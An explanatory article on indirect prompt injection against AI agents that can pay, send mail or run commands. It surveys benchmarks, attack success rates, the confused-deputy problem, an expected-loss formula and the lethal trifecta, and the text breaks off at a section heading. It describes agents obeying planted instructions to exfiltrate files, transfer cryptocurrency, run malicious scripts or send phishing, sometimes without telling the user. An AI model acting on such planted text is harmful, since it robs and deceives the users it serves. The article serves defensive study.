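# Indirect prompt injection against AI agents that can pay, send mail or run commands

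## What indirect prompt injection is and how an agent turns text into action

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that acts on the output of a language model. The attacker puts instructions into something the software will later read, such as a web page, an email, a file or another program's output, and the model follows them as if they were part of its task. The attacker never talks to the model directly. The victim has usually asked for something ordinary, like a summary of an article, and the software reads the attacker's text while doing it.

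An indirect prompt injection against a system that can only write produces a wrong or strange answer. But companies now connect language models to mailboxes, payment accounts and command lines, and attackers have begun to target those systems. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hidden request for $5,000 through PayPal.me on live websites, though it reported no agent that paid. Several security researchers think the damage depends mainly on what the system can do. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, write that the impact grows in proportion to the agent's access to files, credentials and company tools. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that the damage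 is limited to the worst an attacker could do with those tools. How far that is right depends on how an agent turns text into action.

### Models, contexts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes which token is likely to come next, given all the tokens so far. It produces both answers to questions and requests to send an email this way.

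A model's *context* is the single sequence of tokens it works from, which contains the developer's standing rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and any outside material, one after another. The coding agent in OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* could call its tools hundreds of times in a single turn, and the context grows as the agent works, up to a fixed maximum length.

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a user's goal. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps a record from one turn to the next, whereas a model on its own takes one input, returns one output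 and retains nothing.

The model outputs a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details, such as the email tool with a recipient, a subject and a body. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer context, and the cycle normally repeats until it produces an output with no tool call.

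Most tools run in ordinary software that belongs to the developer who built the agent. Some, including web search and web fetching, run on Anthropic's servers, and the agent may do several searches before the developer's program receives anything. A developer who wants to check every action therefore has to know where each one runs.

An agent's *powers* are the actions that its tools, credentials and permissions allow. They are separate from the model's capability. A mediocre model with access to a mailbox can send an email, which a very capable model cannot do without an email tool.

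### One page, from request to summary

Suppose a user gives an agent the address of an article on home insulation and asks for a summary.

1. The software assembles the context: the developer's rules, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call to fetch the address.
3. The software compares the call with its rules, if it has any. It can allow the call, hold it until a person approves, or block it. The user named this address, so the software allows the fetch.
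4. The software downloads the page and turns it into text.
5. It adds that text to the context, after the user's request, and runs the model again.
6. The model outputs a summary. There is no tool call in it, so the loop stops and the user gets an answer.

Now suppose the article also contains an instruction for AI systems to email the user's files to a stranger. This *planted instruction* arrives in step 5 as data, as part of the article the user asked about. In step 6 the model may treat it as a command and output an email tool call instead of the summary.

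Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet. The new call goes back to step 3, where the software can still refuse it or require a *confirmation step*, a pause in which the user must approve an action before the software carries it out. If the agent has no email tool, the call has no effect.

Planted text may be visible on the page or hidden from people. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) reports that hidden text still reached the model in the Bing Chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser.

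The summariser in this example is almost a *read-only agent*, one that can read and report but cannot change anything outside the conversation. But it makes web requests, and each request sends some data to whoever runs the site. Any route by which data can pass from the agent to a third party is an *outward channel*.

### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that task and output a particular phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase. A day later Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May, as "command injection".

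Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a query. A visitor who types SQL where the program expects a name can then make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but added a note in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

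Goodside's examples are *direct* injection because the person at the keyboard supplies the hostile text. Greshake and colleagues introduced *indirect* injection in February 2023. They observed that once an application retrieves documents for itself, an attacker no longer needs access to the application and only has to place text where a search or an inbox will pick it up. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

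The attacker doesn't need to know what the user asked for. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the realistic attacker as someone who can see neither the user's task nor the agent's output, and who therefore writes text that might work on many agents and tasks.

Early attacks could be as simple as a command on a Wikipedia page, and models often followed it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), newer models are less likely to follow such commands, and the most effective attacks now more closely resemble the stories fraudsters tell employees.

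### Why labels do not settle the matter

To defend against injection, developers label the parts of the context that contain their own rules, the user's words and the output of tools. These labels are supposed to give tool output the least authority, but nothing enforces them. A label is just one more influence on the next token, alongside the text it labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even where the label contradicts it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not make a hard security boundary.

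Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the difficulty into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and it is the same list whoever wrote the token. The word "send" in a user's request and the word "send" on a stranger's web page start out identical. Suppose someone inspects the numbers at some point inside the model and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

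½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible guesser is wrong one time in a hundred, and the error reaches zero only when TV is 1.

For single tokens the overlap is certain, since trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. Deeper in the model, the numbers representing each token also depend on the surrounding text, including labels. Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there but do not derive it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but leaves open how small the error could become. The security property that it shows cannot be guaranteed is also narrow. It requires only that refusals and tool calls stay the same when someone re-encodes the same untrusted content. A model that followed every planted instruction, however the attacker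 encoded it, would have that property. The result also does not cover systems in which a separate program, outside the model, authorises the tool calls.

The single sequence is also a design choice, and researchers are trying others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training in which instructions and data sit in typed blocks with identifiers, and the model should follow an instruction only when its identifier is explicitly called. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) goes further and puts the developer's text, the user's text and the model's output in separate streams. In tests on two small open models, this generally lowered the success of both direct and indirect attacks, though the new design and the ordinary one both still performed poorly in a game where the attacker could try repeatedly to extract one secret.

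Even perfect labels would not fully solve the problem, because users often want an agent to follow instructions that it finds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, gives the examples of tool descriptions and add-on skills, which come from outside but which an agent has to follow to be useful. In the extreme case described by He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, so anyone who can edit the file can decide what the agent does, even if the file is correctly labelled.

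### The attack in symbols

Recent papers write all this down compactly. In the version by Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a set of injection tests on a live agent, the context C at each step has four parts:

C = (developer's rules, user's request, agent's own history, outside content)

The rules and the request are trusted. The attacker gets in through the outside content. A function Γ turns the four parts into one sequence of tokens, and the model Π maps that sequence to a proposed action u. If u is a tool call, a gate P takes the context and the action and gives one of three answers:

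P(C, u) ∈ {ALLOW, REVIEW, BLOCK}

If the gate returns ALLOW, the tool runs and its result joins the outside content for the next step. REVIEW pauses the action for a person's approval, and BLOCK denies it. In an undefended agent, the gate allows nearly every action.

The software keeps the parts of the context separate until Γ merges them into the single sequence that the model receives. The gate takes C itself, with the parts still separate, so it can use information about where text came from, which the model cannot be relied on to do.

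He and colleagues add the two competing tasks, the user's T<sub>u</sub> and the attacker's T<sub>m</sub>. A planted instruction compromises the context, and the unaltered model may then propose actions that serve T<sub>m</sub>. Some of these attacks need a tool that the user's task does not, as when a request to summarise email ends in a payment. Others need no extra tool. For example, an agent asked to summarise something and publish the result can end up publishing what the attacker chose. Removing unneeded tools prevents the payment but not the publication, which limits any argument based only on the list of an agent's tools.

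Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the attacker's concrete goal came about. If the model proposes the attacker's payment but the gate blocks it, the attack has failed. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction, according to the test's own definition of success. A test that counted proposals as successes would produce a higher rate for the same agent.

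### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

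The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not specify which one it was using. According to Hardy, the code was correct when first written and "became wrong" when the staff added the permission. The customer's input was just the name of a file.

An agent that can send mail is in the same position as the compiler, and whoever wrote a web page it reads is in the position of the customer. The writer cannot send mail from the user's account but the agent can, so the writer tries to get the agent to do it. Kashyap and colleagues also make this comparison. David C accepts it, but sees no fix for a language model equivalent to the one engineers have for an ordinary confused deputy. Hardy's fix was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer hands over a capability instead of a file name, and the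 compiler then writes the debugging output using only the customer's authority. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and the impact of an attack.

One way to reduce the impact is *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the powers its present task needs. Tymshare's compiler broke that rule because it needed to write to one file but had permission for a whole directory. A narrower permission would have protected the billing information but not the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection. The compiler had to write to the statistics file to do its job, and a customer could have named that file just as easily. An agent that must send mail for its user has the same problem, because it needs the mail tool that an attacker would misuse.

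## How often models follow planted instructions

An agent that has to send mail needs a mail tool, so protection depends partly on the model not using that tool for an attacker. Researchers measure how often this fails by giving an agent an ordinary task, planting an instruction where the agent will read it, and checking whether the attack achieved its goal. Published attack success rates range from 0 to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tests, so a rate means little without details of how the test was set up.

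### AgentDojo and the US government's experiments

Later work built on two collections of tests from 2024. InjecAgent showed that planted instructions could lead agents with tools to take harmful actions or give away private data. AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank, each with its own tools. Every test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

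In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes running AgentDojo on agents powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI also added three attacks that would do more harm. In the first, the agent had a command line on a machine that stood in for the user's computer, and the attacker tried to make it download and run an untrusted program. In the second, the attacker tried to get all of the user's cloud files. In the third, the attacker tried to make the agent send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three.

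The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against one model. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

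The model and its tools were the same whether the agent obeyed 11% or 81% of the time, so how an attacker writes the instruction greatly affects how often an agent obeys it. An agent's powers can be the main factor only in how much harm results once it has obeyed.

### LivePI: one real machine, seven channels

Simulated tools leave out much of what happens in real use, such as whether an email is delivered. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran LivePI on a working installation of OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their own files, mail and chats. The installation had a live browser, accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. The researchers controlled all of these accounts.

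The attacker had five possible goals:

- find wallet secrets on the machine and email them out
- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- fetch and run the attacker's program
- send a stranger a summary of the user's private inbox
- transfer cryptocurrency

Planted instructions arrived through seven channels, three of which were group chats. Zhao and colleagues used every feasible combination of channel, goal and twelve attack styles, which gave 169 cases. They used a language model, GPT-5.3, to judge from the record of each run whether the attack had succeeded. Where a goal left traces in sent mail, transaction records or security settings, they also checked those directly.

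| Channel (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Files on the machine (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

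Instructions planted in group chats worked every time, at least partly because of OpenClaw's own software. It added messages from any group member to the context with the user's label, while tool results got a separate label. The model therefore received a stranger's message marked as a request from its user, even when the stranger had no permission to message the agent privately.

This flaw accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding group chats, the attack success rate falls to 3 in 154 (about 2%) for Claude Opus 4.6 but is still about 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of model therefore made a large difference on the other channels but none in group chats.

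The public web post was a tutorial that the agent fetched as reference material. It is the closest of the seven channels to the web pages where Unit 42 found the hidden payment request, and four of the five models never obeyed it. But the test covered only one kind of page on one site. Each case in the table was also run only once, and there were only four repository cases, so those percentages show that the attack works but are weak evidence of how often it does. One of the models that GPT-5.3 judged was also from its own family.

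### Attacks that the user never notices

A success rate doesn't show whether users find out that the agent followed a planted instruction. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one of the transaction records contains an instruction to change the account password. If the agent changes the password, it might mention this in its answer or report only the March total.

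Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, split the attack success rate into these two outcomes. They ran 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo on four older models: Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used AgentDojo's own checks to determine whether each attack had worked. They then used GPT-4o to classify whether the agent's final answer revealed the attacker's action, and compared its classifications with those of another model and of people.

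The tests covered four existing attacks and a new one designed to go unnoticed. With no defence in place, the new attack succeeded in 32% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, and succeeded unnoticed in 18% to 38%. A little under half of the successes went unnoticed on GPT-4o mini, and four in five did on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An undisguised instruction succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time, which again shows how much the attacker's writing matters when the tools stay the same.

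Attacks that succeed equally often can also differ in how often they go unnoticed. Two of the attacks on Llama 3.3 would be equally dangerous by the usual measure, since each succeeded in about 32% of cases, but one went unnoticed in 2.6% of all cases and the other in 23.8%.

Telling the user about a strange payment in the agent's answer is a much weaker protection than asking for confirmation beforehand. The user can call the bank, but the agent has already sent the money. Disclosure still matters during longer attacks, since a user who suspects nothing will keep using the agent. Lee and colleagues tested only single requests to agents that show the user only a final answer. A user who can watch each step or who continues the conversation might notice more.

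### Figures for current models

The newest comparison across companies is *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor in November 2026. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing collection, GDPval, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while an attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with a system.

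With five tries (k=5), the attack success rate was 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for its Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between 2 and 4 percentage points, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. The average across the 21 models in the original comparison was 34.9%, and the worst, Grok 4.5, reached 91.4%. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates as a merit, but the leading models still did well on it.

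Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. These show that the success rate of attacks depends heavily on what the agent is operating. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

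Safeguards around a model can affect how often attacks succeed as much as the choice of model does. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Both figures are for the model with extended thinking, where it writes out its reasoning before acting. With safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

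Coding agents have done better still. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 0.41% for attacks that adapt to the model, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for the three versions of GPT-5.6 when the instruction came through a tool. The version called Sol had a far lower rate, about 0.05%, when the attacker was the user. GPT-Red, an OpenAI model built to attack other models, generated these direct attacks.

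Public contests attract many more human attackers than a company could employ. One in 2025 drew 1.8 million submissions against several leading agents. Its organisers turned the results into a benchmark called ART, which covers leaks of confidential information and unauthorised payments, among other things. Zhao and colleagues call it an industry standard, but most of it is private to stop developers from fitting their models to the tests. The attacks in the small public part don't work on leading models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of following planted instructions of any model up to June 2026 on an external benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests.

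### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two of these sources. OpenAI's own tests gave it 3.77%, and PromptArmor's gave it 33.3%.

The number of tries could explain some of the gap. If PromptArmor counted an attack as successful when any of five tries worked, a 3.77% success rate per try would give about 17%, assuming the tries were independent. That is half of PromptArmor's figure, so the rest of the gap would have to come from differences in the tasks, the attacks or the protection around the model.

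The same agent behaviour can produce success rates that differ tenfold, depending on whether a test counts attempts or scenarios. If a test makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and one attempt succeeds in each of 30 scenarios and none in the rest, the rate is 3% by attempt (30 of 1,000) and 30% by scenario. Anthropic reports both kinds of figure for its browser agents. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score, where higher is better, and covers only known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside applications. CAISI's experiments show that results from known attacks can be misleading.

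Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but it assessed this partly with a new benchmark.

These percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in test environments, as TechRepublic notes about OpenAI's figures. They are not the chance that a particular company will suffer a breach, which also depends on how often an agent encounters a planted instruction. The tests don't measure that because they supply one every time.

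The tests also leave out slow attacks. An agent with long-term memory can store something from a hostile document and act on it weeks later, in an unrelated task. Chu surveyed 116 papers, 13 of them on benchmarks and evaluation, and found no benchmark that covers attacks persisting from one session to another. An attack described in one of the surveyed papers put false entries into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. That figure covers only the first step of an attack, and a test that ends with the session would miss whatever followed.

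### What repetition does to a small rate

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. At OpenAI's 3.77% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be about 54% after 20 tries. An attacker can easily try again by sending another email or publishing another page.

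Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. CAISI tested attacks with five different goals, which had an average success rate of 57%. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, while the formula predicts nearly 100%. VentureBeat reports that the success rate against Opus 4.6 in its graphical interface rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, it would have passed 78.6% on the eighth.

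The formula fails here because success rates differ between scenarios. Suppose the attack always works in half of the scenarios and never works in the other half. The share of scenarios with at least one success is then 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a thousand. In general, if scenario i has its own success rate p<sub>i</sub>, the share with at least one success after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup>. This is never larger than what the formula gives for the average rate. Repeating the attack mostly helps in scenarios where the model obeys only some of the time.

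Attempts can also be nearly identical. Lee and colleagues set their models to temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so an attacker would learn almost nothing new by repeating the same attack on the same task.

Measured success rates can also be too low. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can write a better one, so later attempts succeed more often than the first. The realistic attacker that He and colleagues describe can't see the agent's output and so has less to learn from. But CAISI's team developed its attacks on one set of tasks and then used them successfully on another, so an attacker can refine an attack on other tasks first.

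When instructions are planted on a web page, each attempt is often a different person's agent reading the same text. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect ten successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If all the agents run on the same model, however, the page may work on many of them or on none. Repeated attempts also help the attacker when safeguards are in place. With safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 was still 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

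### Whether abler models resist better

Newer and stronger models usually follow planted instructions less often than others from the same company on the same test. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, the rate per attempt was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. In PromptArmor's comparison, OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7.

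There are exceptions. PromptArmor found a rate of 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 31.4% for Kimi K3, a gap larger than the margins of error. In LivePI, Kimi K2.5 had a lower overall rate than GPT-5.3-Codex or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, even though it set the record on Gray Swan's benchmark.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from greater ability, because companies also train newer models specifically to resist injection, and both changes arrive in the same release. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested was much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor, but attacks written for it still worked.

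A more capable model can score worse on these tests. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's task, so a model too weak to finish the task passes. This might partly explain why, in Lee and colleagues' tests, the strongest AgentDojo attack succeeded 19.6% of the time against the small GPT-4o mini and 41.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Overall, leading models appear to have become considerably harder to hijack, and a model's general ability appears to be a poor guide to how well it resists injection. For developers choosing a model for an agent, injection tests on the kind of interface the agent will use are a better guide.

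### Whether models obey less when the act is graver

One might hope that a model would forward a harmless email for a stranger but refuse to help with extortion. CAISI's five goals are the best evidence here, because the staff published the results by type of task:

1. send a harmless email to a stranger
2. download and run a malicious script
3. send a stranger a two-factor authentication code, the one-time code that protects a login
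4. send a personalised phishing email to each person the user is meeting that day
5. email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, then demand a ransom

Success rates varied widely around the 57% average, but they didn't fall steadily as the harm grew. The malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, had a high success rate, while the attack on the user's files had a low one.

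The model may have recognised extortion and refused, but the low rate could also come from the task's length. The task has many steps, and a run counts as a failure if the agent misses any of them. An agent that completed each of five steps 85% of the time would finish all five only 44% of the time, even if it never refused. CAISI's tasks differ in both length and seriousness, so they can't separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would keep the wording and number of steps the same and change only the stakes, such as the size of a payment.

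It is also often unclear how serious an action is when the model decides whether to take it. The command to run a script can look the same whether the script is harmless or ruinous. In LivePI's repository cases, the harmful behaviour was in code that the agent fetched or installed during an ordinary coding task. All four cases succeeded against four of the five models, and two succeeded against Opus 4.6. Attackers have every reason to make a seriously harmful action look routine, because a model can't refuse it on those grounds unless it detects the harm.

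## Why the size of the harm depends on the agent's powers

An agent that fails to recognise a harmful instruction can still do only what its tools allow. Mayur Sewani makes this argument in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026 after finding ten planted instructions on live websites. "The impact scales with AI privilege," Sewani writes, rating a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and an agent that can send emails, run terminal commands or make payments as a high-impact target. One of the ten pages contained a command to delete what looked like a backup directory. A summariser could at worst repeat the command, while a coding agent with a command line could delete the files.

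Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, argues that an attack's impact grows with the affected system's sensitivity, privileges and capabilities. OpenAI applies this argument to its own browser agent. Because the agent can take many of the same actions as its user, a successful attack could make it forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files.

None of the three measured how the harm varies with the agent's powers. Unit 42 had little information about which attacks worked, so it graded each planted instruction by what the attacker wanted. It would rate an instruction to send money as high severity even if no agent that read the page could pay.

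### Two meanings of "capability"

"Capability" can mean a model's skill, for instance at writing code or planning a long task. It can also mean an agent's powers, meaning what its tools and credentials permit it to do. Hardy's capability, which grants access to a file, is a permission, and the privilege claim is also about permissions.

An agent's powers can grow without any change to the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a company approves to read a calendar and that later gains access to email, files or payments.

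An agent's powers are also easy to underestimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before the agent needs new authorisation. This includes credentials, network routes and other services that will act on the agent's behalf, so a list of the agent's tools doesn't cover all of it. A warning in the prompt doesn't shrink the blast radius. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, point out that a company may connect an agent to its database through a shared account with broader access than the employee who uses the agent, which gives the agent more power than its user.

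An agent can also gain powers through other agents. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks an agent with no payment tool to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

### A formula for the expected loss

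A simple formula shows how powers combine with everything else that affects the loss:

expected loss = N × p × q × D

- N is the number of times an agent reads a planted instruction
- p is the chance that the model follows it
- q is the chance that the action then goes through
- D is the average loss from each completed action

The attacker's wording mainly affects p. The agent's powers affect the other three. Access to the open web raises N, a missing tool makes q zero, and a spending limit reduces D. But an attacker can also raise q by making a payment look routine to the person who approves it.

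D should cover everyone the attack harms. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes 3,168 attacked runs of web agents. A hijacked run typically harmed more than one of the user, the sellers and the platform.

Published attack success rates usually combine p and q, because an attack counts only if the agent completes it, but they leave out D. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims include the agent's permissions as well as the attack results.

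Multiplying the average chance that an agent follows an injected instruction by the average amount it can lose can misstate the expected loss when the two are correlated. Suppose half of the agents can each lose $5,000 and follow the instruction 2% of the time, while the other half have no money and never follow it. Multiplying the averages, 1% and $2,500, gives an expected loss of $25 per reading if every payment goes through. The true figure is $50, because only the agents with money follow the instruction. Attackers could produce this pattern by aiming their most persuasive text at agents with large accounts.

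### An example with illustrative figures

Suppose 10,000 agents each read one planted instruction and have a 1% chance of following it, so that 100 obey on average. If nothing except a spending limit can stop a payment, the expected loss is:

| Agent | Request for $5,000 | Request for $50 | Request for $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser with no payment tool | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Can spend up to $50 in total | $0 | $5,000 | $300 |
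| Can spend without limit | $500,000 | $5,000 | $300 |

The $50 limit blocks the $5,000 request but not the $3 one. An attacker who knows the limit can ask for exactly $50, so the most these agents can expect to lose is $5,000. The agents without a limit could lose more than $500,000 if the attacker asked for more.

If a better model follows the instruction a tenth as often, 10 agents obey instead of 100, and the agents without a limit lose $50,000 to the $5,000 request. Removing the payment tool reduces the loss to zero. To keep losses as low as the $50 limit does in its worst case, the model would have to follow the instruction no more than 0.01% of the time.

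This comparison makes removing a tool look better than it is, because the formula leaves out the tool's usefulness. A user who wants an agent to buy train tickets gets little from one that can't pay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a year of agent deployments at one organisation, where very narrow permissions left agents working with incomplete information and broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences.

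Removing a tool may not help if the attack doesn't need it. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer networks, and one of its defences blocks the tool that changes network settings. In attacks that aimed to expose sensitive information, the rate of unsafe actions stayed at 100%, the same as with no defence, because the agents could still read the network's layout.

### Why powers are the better factor to control

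Because the formula multiplies its factors, a tenfold cut to any of them has the same effect. The reasons to consider powers more important than wording are therefore who controls each factor and how far it can be reduced.

Attackers choose the wording of the injected instruction, and CAISI's experiments showed that newly written attacks can succeed several times as often as existing ones against the same model. An attacker can also cancel out a tenfold improvement in a model's resistance by getting ten times as many agents to read the instruction. Neither tactic can make an agent spend money if it has no way to pay. Developers and users can limit an agent's powers, and ordinary software can enforce those limits whatever the model outputs.

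Agents are also unlikely ever to stop obeying injected instructions entirely. OpenAI compared prompt injection with scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Text alone usually can't give an agent new powers. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the term "capability abuse" for attacks that get an agent to use permissions it already has. An agent with a command line is a partial exception, because it can use the command line to do what many other tools do. In a PromptArmor demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity, which Willison described in November 2025, the file tools blocked access to a protected file of credentials, so the model read it through the command line. A developer who considered only the file tools would have thought the agent couldn't read the credentials.

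### The lethal trifecta

Some powers are dangerous mainly in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally, which gives the agent an outward channel

The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by collecting the private data and sending it through the outward channel. A single connector can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public reports, which anyone can file, open private code, and propose changes in a way that exposed that code.

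Each condition corresponds to a factor in the formula. Without untrusted content, the agent reads no planted instructions, so N is zero. Without private data, there is nothing to steal, so D is zero. Without an outward channel, the agent can't send the data out, so q is zero. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, however persuasive the planted text is. Willison contrasts this with products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest of the three to remove.

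The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker can make an agent delete files or send money without leaking any private data. *SIR* (2026) reports 50 test attacks on agents that operate a computer, repeated with three models. Attacks meant to delete or alter files succeeded more often than data theft against all three. Data theft succeeded in a fifth of attempts against Claude 4.6, and in a tenth against Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 4.8. Each category contains few attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a developer who checked only for the trifecta would miss some of the most successful attacks.

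The three conditions also don't cover the PayPal.me request. An agent that browses the web with a payment account but no private data doesn't meet all three, yet it could still send the $5,000.

### The Agents Rule of Two
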